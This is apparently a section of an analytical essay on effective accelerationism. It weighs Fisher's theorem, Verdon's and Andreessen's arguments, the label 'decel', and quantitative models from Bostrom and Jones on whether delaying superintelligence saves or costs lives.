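The case for variance rests on a theorem that the biologist and statistician Ronald Fisher published in 1930. Its simplest version takes a population of several types. Type *i* makes up a share *pᵢ* of the population and grows at a constant rate *rᵢ*, and the average growth rate is *r̄*. Types that grow faster than average increase their share, at a rate of *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*). It follows that

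d*r̄*/d*t* = Σ *pᵢ*(*rᵢ* − *r̄*)² = Var(*r*)

In words, average fitness rises at a rate equal to the variance in fitness. If half a population grows by 1% a year and half by 3%, the average growth rate starts at 2% and at first rises by about 0.01 percentage points a year. If both halves grew at the same rate, the average would not change. Fisher's own version covers sexual reproduction and counts only the variance that parents pass on through the separate effects of their genes, and only the part of the change in average fitness that natural selection causes.

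This supports a modest version of the e/acc claim, that selection requires differences. But "fitness" in the theorem means only how fast something multiplies. Variance among hospital bacteria helps them become resistant to antibiotics, which harms patients. Companies, too, can multiply by serving their customers or by passing costs on to other people. Jezos and bayeslord do not mention pollution or any other cost to outsiders, although these costs are the usual reason for regulating a market.

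The theorem also assumes that a type which fails merely loses its share. That is true of a start-up that goes bankrupt, but not of an experiment that could kill everyone, including the people who declined to take part. Hsu, who is friendly to e/acc, raised this problem with Verdon, suggesting that a critic would want to keep as much variance as possible and cut off only the outcomes that go very badly for humans. Verdon replied that "you can't make that trade", because the rare, unpredictable events that a cautious society would suppress are also where great innovations come from.

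That answer has some merit, because nobody can sort every experiment into good and bad beforehand. But society sometimes restricts dangerous work without stopping the rest. Only two laboratories in the world may keep the smallpox virus, and other medical research has continued. Verdon needs to show that dangerous AI cannot be separated from useful AI in the same way, and he cannot do that with Fisher's theorem.

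The best part of the *Notes* is its argument against top-down control, which does not depend on physics. Officials see only some of what happens in a society, and information loses detail on its way up to them and again when they fit it into models simple enough for a person to understand. A central authority is also fragile, since anyone who corrupts the top controls everything below it. The economist Friedrich Hayek made much the same point about scattered knowledge in the 1940s. That point is a good reason to doubt detailed plans for an economy, but a weaker objection to banning one dangerous act, because officials can enforce a ban without a model of the whole economy.

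### From a tendency to a duty

Even if the physics were right and the universe did favour civilisations that capture more energy, it wouldn't follow that anyone should help. The philosopher David Hume pointed out in the eighteenth century that facts alone can't establish what people ought to do. A reader of the *Notes* illustrated the point with a story about a doctor who could treat a woman's cancer but declines, because the "will of the universe" is for her nutrients to return to the ecosystem. The LessWrong essay adds that nature also had a "penchant for infant death", which people were right to resist. It also questions how strong the universe's preference can be if people are free to ignore it, since someone who falls out of an aeroplane can't choose to ignore gravity.

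Verdon's best answer starts from a desire most people already have, which is for something of theirs to last, such as their children, their country or their ideas. In a changing world, whatever stands still loses to whatever adapts faster. So anyone with that desire has a reason to speed up, which Verdon puts as "accelerate or die". This avoids Hume's objection, because the goal comes from the person and the facts only show how to reach it.

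The answer works only if acceleration makes survival more likely, which AI safety advocates deny. They also want their children to survive, and they think building superintelligence too soon is the most likely way to lose them. Thermodynamics can't show which side is right. The threat of being overtaken is a reason not to slow down alone, but not a reason to oppose everyone slowing down together. Hsu saw this and said the cautious would therefore need a world government. Verdon replied that such a government would attract people who want power for themselves, which is a serious worry, but a political rather than a thermodynamic one.

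Verdon also argues that pleasure and pain are poor measures of what is good. He told Hsu that they are only noisy signals of whether a creature is likely to persist, so it makes more sense to measure persistence directly. But a dying patient wants morphine even though it will not help her survive. Verdon does not hold this view consistently. He said that suffering is "not even an objective thing" in physics, but also that he opposes the doomers because the regime they want would cause a lot of suffering.

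His claim that progress is inevitable has a similar tension. He said that people "don't actually have the power to stop progress", yet he believes AI policy would have gone badly if nobody had pushed back. Both can be true if the outcome is fixed and people can affect only its timing and the damage along the way. But then the reasons for choosing one path over another are ordinary human ones, such as freedom and long life, and the argument no longer relies on the will of the universe.

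### Who counts as a decel?

The first use of "decel" is hard to date. In July 2022, Jezos and bayeslord wrote of "proponents of deceleration and AGI alarmists", but used neither "decel" nor "doomer". AGI is artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can. By the end of 2023, both words were familiar enough for journalists to explain them. Michelle Santiago Cortés, in *E/acc rising*, defined decels as "de-accelerationists/de-growthers" and listed them beside doomers and "safetycels", who want safety to come first. The word "safetycel" suggests that people associated "decel" with "incel", internet slang for a man who is celibate against his will.

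People are called doomers for what they expect to happen, and decels for wanting to slow change down. A researcher who fears that AI will kill everyone but still builds it, hoping to make it safer, is a doomer but hardly a decel. Someone who wants to shrink the economy to protect the climate is a decel, even if they have never thought about superintelligence.

The word puts at least four groups of people together:

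| Group | What they want to slow | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Degrowth campaigners | Production and consumption as a whole | Ecological and social harm |
| Regulators | Particular products or companies | Harm to the public |
| Timid employees of large technology firms | Ambitious projects at work | Comfort and promotion, according to their accusers |
| AI safety advocates | The most advanced AI | Loss of control, or extinction |

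The New Atlantis described decels as having a "passive, overly cautious approach to the future", and suggested that the typical decel was someone who had settled for a middling job at a big company. Jezos focused on growth, writing that "acceleration is the only option, degrowth is death". *Accelerate or Die! Guillaume Verdon and the e/acc Movement*, Verdon's episode of the investor Joe Lonsdale's podcast, introduced e/acc as a counterforce to "the degrowth and doomer movements", as if the two movements naturally belonged together.

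According to e/acc, a society's prospects depend on how freely it experiments, and anyone who restricts experiments does the same kind of damage, whatever their motive. Someone who accepts this has a reason to call all such people "decels".

For someone who rejects the accelerationist view, the word "decel" obscures most of the dispute because it groups together people with different objections. The standard reply to degrowth is that poor people need economic growth, but that doesn't answer someone who wants growth and fears superintelligence. Nor would banning superintelligence address a complaint about car exhaust. Whether "decel" fairly describes AI safety advocates depends on what else they want to slow, and many of them want most technology to advance faster.

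The founders did make one exception, for work on alignment. Bayeslord complained about people who said that e/acc opposed such work, and wrote that "we think reliability engineering is valuable work". A decel, then, is someone who wants society to wait for the results of that work.

### The movement and the word by 2026

E/acc first spread as a label. By December 2023, Andreessen, Tan and several dozen other well-known people in technology had aligned themselves with e/acc, some by adding the term to their Twitter names. Santiago Cortés counted at least seven variants of the label and quoted a joke that they were "pronouns for tech people".

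In November 2023 the board of OpenAI dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned within days. According to *The ideologies fighting for the soul (and future) of AI*, one of the loudest explanations was that effective altruists on the board were fighting e/accs on the staff. This story supplied a reason for the dismissal when the board had not given a satisfying one. There was very little evidence for it, but it made e/acc look like one of two sides in a war over AI.

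Verdon told Greer in 2026 that his side had won, "at least for now." He said he was broadly aligned with the Trump administration, which he considered libertarian on AI, though he thought the trend might be reversing. His main evidence is that the administration shares his opinions, but it could have come to favour deregulation without being persuaded by his thermodynamic arguments. Investors and AI companies had their own reasons to oppose new rules.

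Hostility to effective altruism has spread well beyond Twitter. Mathur (2026) reported in *P(doom)* that on 16 September 2026 an account linked to the US Department of War posted that "the United States will NEVER be an effective altruist country". In the same month, Johnston wrote that arguments against AI safety had persuaded several politicians and even the White House.

In the interview with Hsu, Verdon talked constantly about "doomers" and hardly ever about "decels". He objected more to the concentration of power than to caution itself. He fears that a single company or government will control the strongest AI and use it to dominate everyone else, and he wants open-source models to spread the technology. Many people who worry about AI share that fear but disagree about the remedy. *The AI safety debate is confusing* (McQue, 2026) describes many competing groups rather than two sides,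 and "decel" is a poor word for telling them apart.

Verdon has also changed his view of regulation. He said that he used to want pure decentralisation and now thinks "a balance is important". He argued that because so little information reaches the top of a society, those at the top should make only a few simple decisions, as a central bank does when it sets one interest rate. He allowed that AI might eventually need some rules of this kind, but he wants none until people understand how the technology works.

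## Why did the Techno-Optimist Manifesto list existential risk among its enemies?

E/acc's most powerful ally was the investor Marc Andreessen, who co-wrote Mosaic, the first widely used web browser, and co-founded Netscape and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z). *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023) supported the movement's enthusiasm with a more conventional economic argument and brought it a larger audience. The essay was published on 16 October 2023, runs to about 5,200 words and ends with a list of 56 "patron saints". The list is alphabetical, and Jezos and bayeslord come first because their Twitter names begin with an @.

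The manifesto lists "existential risk" first among the names it gives to a long campaign against technology. Andreessen included it because of his beliefs about growth and about who controls machines.

### Growth without limit

Andreessen begins with economic growth. He writes that societies, "like sharks, grow or die", and that everything good is "downstream of growth". Growth can come from more people, more natural resources or better technology. Rich countries are losing population and resources are limited, so he thinks technology is the only source that can last for ever. Economists measure technological progress as productivity growth, which means producing more from fewer inputs. As productivity rises, prices fall and wages rise. He concludes that more technology can solve any material problem, including those technology caused.

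Much of this is ordinary economics. James Pethokoukis told Andreessen in an interview soon afterwards, *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, that the passage on productivity could come from any college textbook. But no textbook supports the conclusion. A society solves the problems its technology causes by noticing the damage and inventing a remedy, and after extinction nobody would be left to do either.

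Andreessen thinks free markets are the best way to organise all this because prices carry knowledge that no planner could collect. He also cites the economist William Nordhaus's estimate that inventors capture only about 2% of the value they create, and calls innovation "inherently philanthropic" because everyone else gets the rest. The economics blogger Noah Smith endorsed the manifesto, but argues in *Thoughts on techno-optimism* that private investors will spend too little on research if outsiders get most of the benefit. He therefore wants governments to pay for much of it, as they did with the Human Genome Project and the technology behind the internet.

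The same reasoning applies to harm. A company whose AI endangered everyone would bear only a small part of the loss, so it would take bigger risks than the public would want. Andreessen does not consider this case.

Andreessen calls the combination of markets and technology the "techno-capital machine", a term he takes from Nick Land. He argues that cheaper goods leave people with money to spend on new wants, and entrepreneurs invent things to satisfy them. Because human wants are endless, this cycle never has to stop, and accelerationism means deliberately pushing it along. The manifesto doesn't invoke thermodynamics, and Andreessen, unlike the founders of e/acc, puts humans first. He says the machine works for them and may be "the most pro-human thing there is".

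Crooked Timber's *The Religion of the Engineers; and Hayek Its True Prophet* (2023) compares the manifesto with *Power and Progress*, by the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. They describe the belief that technology is carrying everyone towards a better world, and that present troubles are only birth pangs, as a mythology. In their account, ordinary people shared in the gains when they had enough power to claim them, unlike British textile workers in the 1810s.

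The last step joins intelligence to energy. Intelligence supplies ideas and energy makes them real, so each can produce more of the other. Andreessen wants to "drive them both to infinity", until physical goods are as cheap as pencils and the population reaches 50 billion or more. He would first raise everyone to the American level of energy use and then multiply it by 1,000. Americans use about 9 kilowatts each, so for 8 billion people this comes to more than 70,000 terawatts. That is about 40% of the sunlight that reaches the Earth, and nearly all the energy used would end up as heat. He also hopes to settle other planets, so the heat would not all have to be released on Earth.

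Andreessen's argument contains two kinds of optimism. When he writes that the machine "spirals continuously upward", he sounds like the kind of determinist whose view Danaher thought indefensible. Near the end, though, he quotes the physicist David Deutsch, who says that the future is open and that people therefore have a duty to fight for a better world. This is close to Danaher's agency-based optimism. But an open future can also go badly, and people who point out how are helping to fight for a better one.

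### The enemies

Andreessen writes, "We have enemies," and adds that they are bad ideas rather than bad people. He claims that a "mass demoralization campaign" has attacked technology and life for six decades, and he lists twelve names it has used. One is existential risk. Four come from environmentalism: sustainability, de-growth, "the limits of growth" and the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals for 2030. Three come from business: stakeholder capitalism, social responsibility and ESG (environmental, social and governance standards for investors). The other four are tech ethics, risk management, the precautionary principle, and "trust and safety", internet companies' term for their work against abuse.

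If everything good depends on growth, and lasting growth depends on technology, then any idea that slows technology threatens everything good. That would explain most of the manifesto's list of enemies. To include existential risk from AI, Andreessen also needs to believe that no machine could be dangerous enough to justify slowing down. He does, writing that people "will always be the masters of technology".

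AI safety advocates dispute this. Many of them could accept everything Andreessen says about growth and still fear a system that nobody controls. The manifesto uses the phrase "existential risk" only once and contains no argument against their view, although Andreessen had given his reasons for dismissing the danger in an essay that June. The closest the manifesto comes to an argument is calling the fear of being mastered by technology a "victim mentality" and humans "the apex predator". But humans became the apex predator by being more intelligent than other animals, which is why some people worry about building something more intelligent than humans.

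Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* suggests a kinder reading, in which Andreessen put the enemies' names in quotation marks to show that they are fine concepts that people have taken too far. His own firm has a written code of ethics, and he sat on the board of Meta, which employs many people in trust and safety. On this reading, he objects to existential risk only when people use it as a pretext for stopping things.

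The interview partly supports that. Andreessen told Pethokoukis that "all new technologies bring risks", and that people should reduce them while moving forward. This is risk management, which is on his list of enemies. He also conceded that some people who fear AI are sincere, but he called their fear hysteria and never said what a reasonable concern about extinction would be.

Andreessen's account of where the ideas came from is weak. He calls them "zombie ideas, many derived from Communism", and in his interview with Pethokoukis he traced the mentality to Communism and to Fabianism, a British movement for gradual socialism. But he also said that in the decades before the Second World War, one of the big arguments for Communism was that technological progress would finally make it work. By his own account, then, the Communists were techno-optimists. The manifesto's phrase "the limits of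 growth" recalls *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 report for the Club of Rome, which an Italian industrialist from Fiat co-founded. The philosopher Nick Bostrom brought the term "existential risk" into use in 2002, and he was a transhumanist who hoped technology would take people beyond their biological limits.

Andreessen then says the people who hold these ideas suffer from *ressentiment*, Friedrich Nietzsche's word for the bitterness that the weak turn into a morality. He offers to help them out of their "self-imposed labyrinth of pain". This is hard to reconcile with his promise that the enemies are not people. The diagnosis is also unlikely to fit AI researchers, who have done very well out of the technology they warn about. Even those who are resentful can be right about a danger.

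Some readers doubted that the campaign existed. Meyer (2023), in *Marc Andreessen's 'Techno-Optimist Manifesto' is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, quoted the claim that "we are told to be angry, bitter, and resentful about technology" and asked, "Are we?" Andreessen conceded to Pethokoukis that most people love technology and that public trust in big technology companies had hardly fallen, but said he was aiming at elites because they make policy. His example was officials who were then keeping SpaceX's Starship rocket on the launch pad out of concern for a bird. Such officials have little in common with researchers who fear extinction, but both may ask a company to wait.

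### Precaution and nuclear power

Andreessen names the precautionary principle twice, first in the list and then separately as an enemy. He says it "would have prevented virtually all progress since man first harnessed fire". He defined it for Pethokoukis as the idea that society should not allow a new technology until someone has proved it harmless. He called the principle a "universal solvent" for stopping all new technology because nobody can prove that anything is harmless.

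His criticism is fair if the principle means what he says. Matt Ridley, another of the manifesto's patron saints, objects in *How Innovation Works* that the European Union's version considers an innovation's possible hazards but not its likely benefits, and so favours old dangers over new ones. But there are milder versions, such as the one in the 1992 Rio Declaration, which would not have prevented anyone from lighting a fire. The governments that signed it agreed only that a lack of full scientific certainty was no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage.

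Andreessen also says that the inventors of the precautionary principle wanted to prevent the large-scale use of nuclear power. He thinks preventing this may be the worst mistake Western society has made in his lifetime. Historians usually trace the principle to German environmental policy in the early 1970s, where air pollution was a central concern, though German opponents of nuclear power did use similar arguments.

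His account of American history is also inaccurate. The manifesto says that Richard Nixon called for 1,000 nuclear plants by 2000, but in the interview he gave the date as 1980. He also told Pethokoukis that Nixon then created the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which approved no new plant for 40 years. Gerald Ford signed the law that created the commission, two months after Nixon resigned. The commission gave no permission to start building a new reactor between 1978 and 2012, but in those years it licensed dozens already under construction. American utilities cancelled more than 100 reactor orders, partly because of tighter rules and partly because demand for electricity grew more slowly than forecast and borrowing became expensive.

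None of this refutes Andreessen's main point that too much caution about nuclear power did great harm. He told Pethokoukis that millions of people die every year from the smoke of burning wood and other biomass at home, and that cleaner energy would save them. Matthew Yglesias, who accused Andreessen of the techno-optimist's fallacy, agrees with much of this. He writes in Slow Boring that activists in the 1970s made the rules so burdensome that nuclear power became unprofitable, and that some of their leaders opposed cheap energy itself. One of them, Amory Lovins, said it would be "a little short of disastrous" to discover a clean, cheap and abundant source of energy.

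Yglesias denies that this means there should be no regulation, since nobody wants power stations to flush their waste down the toilet or Walmart to sell tactical nuclear weapons. He also denies that the nuclear case settles anything about AI. If aliens with advanced technology were due to land tomorrow, he writes, most people would be both excited and scared, and they could not tell from a general belief in progress which feeling was right.

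Most of the philosophical literature on existential risk does not use the precautionary principle as Andreessen defines it. It uses expected value, which means multiplying how good or bad an outcome would be by its probability. A delay to advanced AI is then worthwhile if

Δ*p* × *L* > *C*

Here Δ*p* is how much the delay lowers the probability of extinction, *L* is everything extinction would destroy, and *C* is everything people lose by waiting, including lives. In a 2013 paper, Bostrom took *L* to be at least 10¹⁶ future human lives. Lowering the risk by a millionth of a percentage point, or 10⁻⁸, would then be worth 100 million lives.

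Unlike the strict precautionary principle, this test can favour speed. If delay would not make AI safer, Δ*p* is zero and waiting only delays the benefits. The test can also favour nuclear power, which has large benefits and whose worst accidents fall far short of extinction. That explains how Yudkowsky and Soares can support both nuclear energy and risky medical trials, which people who demanded proof of harmlessness first could not support.

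The test is weak when *L* is as large as Bostrom's figure, because even a minute Δ*p* then outweighs almost any downside, and nobody can measure a Δ*p* that small. This helps Andreessen, since a critic can fairly say that the test is still a form of precaution. An advocate can avoid this objection by counting only people now alive and claiming a substantial probability, but then she has to argue for that probability.

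Some campaigners do reverse the burden of proof. PauseAI's demand for provable safety is very close to Andreessen's definition of the precautionary principle, though it covers only one technology. A narrower version of the principle might support that demand. In 2014 the risk analyst Nassim Nicholas Taleb and colleagues proposed reserving the precautionary principle for threats of irreversible ruin on a global scale. They thought ordinary cost-benefit analysis was sufficient for local uses of nuclear energy, because the harm would be local and scientists had studied it thoroughly. Someone who accepts this version can want more reactors and still want proof of safety from the builders of superintelligence.

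Andreessen's best argument against precaution is also about expected harm. He uses the French economist Frédéric Bastiat's idea that people notice what they can see and ignore what never happened, such as cures that went undiscovered because of a rule. He applies this to medicine when he calls deaths from slowing AI "a form of murder." But prevented catastrophes are unseen too, so a full account has to include them along with the undiscovered cures.

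### Prometheus, Marinetti and Russell

Early in the manifesto, Andreessen complains that the myth of Prometheus "haunts our nightmares" in updated forms such as Frankenstein, Oppenheimer and the Terminator. He told Pethokoukis that fire cooks food and keeps wolves away but is also a weapon, and that people were right to keep it. "We are in charge of the tool," he said.

Andreessen's examples are less alike than he suggests. In the Greek myth, Zeus punishes Prometheus for giving people fire, not for any harm the fire does. Oppenheimer's bomb worked as its makers intended, and the danger lay in who might use it. In the *Terminator* films, the machines turn on the people who built them. Only this last story resembles the fear of losing control of AI, because nobody in it controls the machines.

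Andreessen also paraphrases what he calls only "a manifesto of a different time and place", which the poet Filippo Tommaso Marinetti wrote in 1909 to launch Italian Futurism. It called for poetry to be a violent assault on unknown forces, and Andreessen replaced "poetry" with "technology". Marinetti went on to co-write the Fascist Manifesto of 1919, and Andreessen also lists him as a patron saint of techno-optimism. That list includes Andy Warhol and the fictional John Galt, so Marinetti's place on it is poor evidence of Andreessen's politics. The paraphrase is better evidence of his attitude to danger. Marinetti admired danger for its own sake, and Andreessen declares a belief in "risk, in leaps into the unknown", but counting danger as a benefit makes it impossible to weigh a gamble properly.

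Bertrand Russell is an even stranger choice of patron saint. In 1955 he and Albert Einstein issued a manifesto warning that hydrogen bombs might put an end to the human race, which is now called an existential risk.

### The reception

Technology executives, including Tobias Lütke of Shopify and Brian Armstrong of Coinbase, praised the manifesto. Pethokoukis had yet to find a word he disagreed with. When journalists attacked its economics, he blamed "silly tales of 'late capitalism'" in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*. The economist Robin Hanson mostly agreed with it, but wrote on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that he found it hard to imagine the manifesto moving anyone to action.

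A person can accept most of Andreessen's manifesto and still make an exception for AI, as the statistician Nate Silver did. He counted about 108 statements in it and, in his book *On the Edge* (2024), agreed with 84% of them. He thought others were exaggerated, and he rejected accelerationism where AI might threaten human existence.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who has founded two AI companies, was much more hostile, but he too calls himself a techno-optimist. In *Two kinds of Techno-Optimism*, he argued that optimists should look for risks and work on them so that the promised benefits arrive, instead of treating people who notice the risks as the enemy. He pointed out that Andreessen praises nuclear power without mentioning Chernobyl or nuclear war, and never acknowledges that airworthiness rules have made flying extremely safe. The aviation example is a good one because those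 rules haven't stopped people from flying. But Marcus was careless when he complained that Andreessen cited no empirical study, since the 2% figure comes from one.

Other critics shared some of Andreessen's hopes. Meyer wanted the same abundance but thought Andreessen had attacked every position between his own and the view that there is no good in AI at all. The New Atlantis' *For Whom Shall We Build?* appreciated much of his call to build, but asked why going faster would matter "if nobody’s left in the car".

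Smith offered the most careful defence, though it required several changes. He wanted to take bureaucracy, monopolies and the state off the list of enemies and use them, because Bell Labs, which invented the transistor, was part of a monopoly. He also made sustainability part of techno-optimism, using the example of a small band of people who live on fruit and learn to cook the seeds. They eat better until the trees die out, because nobody has left any seeds to grow. Smith's remedy is another invention, planting orchards, which works as long as the people notice the problem while they still have seeds.

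He attributed the wish to slow technology to a lack of faith in society. He argued that scientists who refuse to build something think they can judge its proper use better than everyone else can. This may describe some people who refused to work on nuclear weapons, but not someone who fears that an uncontrollable AI would leave society with no choice. Smith himself thinks progress will benefit people only if they choose the right policies. The political scientist Dave Karpf replied that anyone who believes this is really a "tech pragmatist".

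### Andreessen's position by 2026

Andreessen has become more openly political since the manifesto, which called techno-optimism "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy". Nine months later, *The Little Tech Agenda* (Andreessen and Horowitz, 2024) called bad government policies the "#1 threat" to technology start-ups and declared American technological supremacy "a first class political issue". Bad government policies were a much narrower target than the manifesto's, and easier to lobby against.

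Andreessen has not withdrawn the original list. On 1 January 2026 his firm reissued an October 2023 podcast episode, *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto with Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz*, with a link to the full text.

Marcus has come closer to Andreessen on one item, existential risk. In *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, published that September, Marcus (2026) dismissed predictions of extinction by 2030 as "absurd end-of-the-world fantasies" that had made matters worse. He still thought AI was already causing harm and that many of its risks were real.

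## Does slowing AI cost lives?

Arithmetic can partly settle Andreessen's charge of murder. In a passage that TechRadar reprinted as a quote of the day, he says that AI could fix many common causes of death, "from car crashes to pandemics to wartime friendly fire", and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". If people stop an AI from existing, he calls the deaths it would have prevented "a form of murder". 404 Media's *Marc Andreessen Manifesto Says AI Regulation “Is a Form of Murder”* took him to mean that impeding AI in any way is a form of murder.

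He makes a factual claim, that slower AI means more deaths, and a moral claim, that whoever slows it is a kind of killer. Meyer, writing in Fortune (2023), asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow AI in science and medicine. Few safety advocates do, but the general systems they want to slow may be the ones that cure cancer.

### The break-even point

Suppose that *D* people die each year and that AI would prevent a share *f* of those deaths. A delay of *T* years then costs *fDT* lives. If *N* people are alive and the delay lowers the probability of extinction by *r*, it also saves *rN* lives on average. Counting only people now alive, and counting each death equally, delay saves lives when

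*r* > *fDT* / *N*

About 60 million of the world's 8 billion people die each year. If AI would prevent every death, a one-year delay would result in 60 million deaths and would break even if it lowered the risk of extinction by 0.75 percentage points. A delay that cut the risk from 10% to 9% would save 80 million lives on average, more than the delay would lose, but a cut to 9.5% would save only 40 million. The table gives the break-even point, in percentage points, for other values.

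| Share of deaths AI would prevent | 6-month delay | 1 year | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.375 | 0.75 | 7.5 | 22.5 |
| 50% | 0.19 | 0.375 | 3.75 | 11.25 |
| 10% | 0.04 | 0.075 | 0.75 | 2.25 |

If delay doesn't make AI safer, *r* is zero and Andreessen is right that slowing AI leads to preventable deaths. Each year of delay would mean 6 million such deaths if AI could prevent a tenth of all deaths, and 60 million if it could prevent them all. If delay makes AI more dangerous, for instance by letting careless developers take the lead, people would face that added danger as well as these deaths.

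Andreessen's examples imply a small *f*. Car crashes kill about 1.2 million people a year, or 2% of all deaths. If AI prevented only those, the break-even point for a one-year delay would be 0.015 points. For *f* to approach 100%, AI would have to cure ageing. New treatments take years to test and distribute, so AI would prevent few deaths in its first year. But if AI arrives a year late, so do all the later cures, so *f* should be the share of deaths that AI would prevent once its treatments are in general use.

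The formula slightly overstates the case for speed, because someone who dies during the delay would have lived only if the AI had not killed everyone. With a 20% risk of extinction, the one-year threshold falls from 0.75 points to about 0.6. Counting years of life instead of deaths can lower it further. If extinction would take about 40 years from the average person and a new heart drug might give an elderly patient ten, the threshold would be about 0.19 points. But if AI can stop ageing, the patient and the average person could both lose centuries, and the threshold rises again.

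Nobody has measured *r*. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) estimated that delaying superintelligence by a year would reduce the risk from AI by about 1% and add only 0.0001% of natural risk. If the 1% means a full percentage point, the delay is narrowly worth it even if AI would prevent every death. The same essay put the existential risk from nuclear war at about 1 in 1,000 per century, so an extra year of exposure to it hardly changes the answer.

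### Whose lives count?

The threshold changes enormously if future people count. Bostrom (2003) supposed in *Astronomical Waste* that 10 billion people could live around each of the 10 trillion stars in the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes the Milky Way. On that assumption, every second of delay in settling the supercluster forfeits more than 10 trillion potential lives.

Bostrom nonetheless concluded that reducing existential risk matters more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, so a short delay loses a tiny fraction of the future, while extinction loses all of it. Since one per cent of a billion years is 10 million years, he thought that lowering existential risk by one percentage point was worth a delay of more than 10 million years. By that standard, a one-year delay would be worthwhile even if it lowered the risk by only a ten-millionth of a percentage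 point.

Bostrom added that someone who cares mainly about existing people must weigh those people's risk of dying of old age against their risk of dying in a catastrophe. In *A Simple Model of AGI Deployment Risk*, Binder (2021) was surprised by how easily a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity, and worried that selfish people who valued their own survival should gamble more.

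Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, took up the case of existing people. He compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal, since 170,000 people die every day without it. The average person has about 40 years left. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old in a rich country, life expectancy would be about 1,400 years. If *x* is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it now gives people more years on average than never launching it when

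(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below 97%. If superintelligence added only 20 years to the average life, the limit would be 33%. These limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching, so they give no reason to launch now instead of in ten years. Bostrom notes that even Yudkowsky and Soares seem to favour building superintelligence eventually.

To find the best date, he assumed that safety research lowers the risk by a constant fraction each year. If the risk starts at *p*₀ and shrinks at a continuous rate *k*, the best time to launch is

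*t*\* = (1/*k*) × ln[*p*₀(*m*₀ + *k*) / (*m*₀ − *m*₁)]

Here *m*₀ is the yearly chance of dying before superintelligence, which Bostrom sets at 1/40, and *m*₁ is the chance afterwards, 1/1,400. When the expression in square brackets is 1 or less, the best time is now. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* gives these waits, among others:

| Yearly fall in the risk | Starting risk 5% | 20% | 50% | 95% |
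|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No wait | No wait | No wait | No wait |
| 1% | No wait | No wait | No wait | 14.3 years |
| 10% | No wait | 8 months | 9.4 years | 15.5 years |
| 50% | 7 months | 2.6 years | 3.9 years | 4.8 years |
| 90% | 8 months | 1.3 years | 1.7 years | 2 years |

The waits are longest when research makes slow but steady progress. Waiting is useless if there is no progress, and the work is soon finished if progress is very fast.

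Some of these waits are too short because Bostrom's death rate is too high for the near future. A 1-in-40 chance of dying each year would mean 200 million deaths a year among 8 billion people, but his own figure of 170,000 a day comes to 62 million. The risk isn't constant for people with 40 years left on average, since most face a low risk now and a much higher one in old age. With today's death rate of about 0.75%, his formula gives a wait of about 11 years for a 20% risk instead of eight months, or perhaps nine or ten years allowing for aging. A starting risk of 5% that falls by a tenth each year still gives no reason to wait. The simple break-even calculation gives the same results, since a tenth of 20% is two points, well above the threshold, and a tenth of 5% is only half a point.

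Bostrom's other adjustments matter less. If the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year, the wait is 11.3 years when people value the distant future less, 6.7 years when life after superintelligence is also twice as good, and 8.4 years when people are also somewhat averse to gambling with their lives.

He then drops the assumption of constant progress. Researchers can learn more about a system's safety once they can test the system itself, so he expects a burst of progress at that stage and thinks a pause would be most useful then. His slogan is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning developers should reach the capability quickly and then perhaps wait some months or a few years before using it widely. This contradicts Andreessen, who opposes *any* deceleration, but it is also an argument against pausing now.

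An average also hides conflicts between people's interests. A healthy 20-year-old in a rich country has roughly a 0.07% chance of dying within a year, so a one-year delay is in her interest if it lowers the risk of extinction by more than 0.07 percentage points. For an 80-year-old with a 5% chance of dying, the delay would have to lower that risk by almost 5 points. Bostrom thinks giving priority to the worst off favours speed, because the old, the sick and the poor have less to lose and more to gain.

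Not everyone's view of speed follows from what they stand to gain at their age, however. In *Full speed ahead*, the mathematician Olle Häggström calls accelerationism "abhorrent" in present circumstances, although at 58 he has more to gain from speed than most people. He reads Bostrom as mostly in favour of rushing, but Bostrom himself writes that his analysis does not on its own support any particular policy.

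### How much risk is wealth worth?

Accelerationists promise wealth as well as long life. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023), the Stanford economist Charles Jones asked how much extinction risk that wealth would justify. He began with American estimates that value a year of life at about $250,000, or roughly six times average annual consumption per person of $40,000.

In Jones's example, AI makes the economy grow by 10% a year but brings a 1% chance of extinction each year. Another year of AI would bring a gain worth 10% of a year's consumption and an expected loss worth 6%, so society should continue using AI. If the risk is 2%, the expected loss is 12%, and society should stop immediately. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the trade-off.

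As people grow richer, extra goods add less to their lives and staying alive matters more, so at some point even the 1% risk is too high. That point depends on γ, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. If γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, making people 55 times richer at a one-in-three risk of extinction. If γ is 2, it should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the total risk has reached 4%.

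In a second model, people take the whole risk when they adopt the AI. The table gives the highest risk of extinction they should accept, depending on what the AI would do for them.

| γ | Growth of 10% a year | Infinite consumption at once | Growth of 10% and half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% |

When γ is 2 or 3, even infinite wealth is worth only a small risk, because goods can improve a life only up to a limit. Doubling life expectancy from 100 to 200 years is worth a much larger risk. Andreessen's case for speed is therefore much stronger when he talks about preventable deaths than when he talks about making goods as cheap as pencils.

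In this model, giving more weight to future generations can either lower or raise the acceptable risk. It falls towards zero if AI brings only wealth, but can rise above 90% if AI also halves the death rate, because everyone born later lives longer too. But Jones, like Bostrom with the 97% limit, compares AI now with no AI ever. Someone who could launch the same AI later at a lower risk would have no reason to accept such odds.

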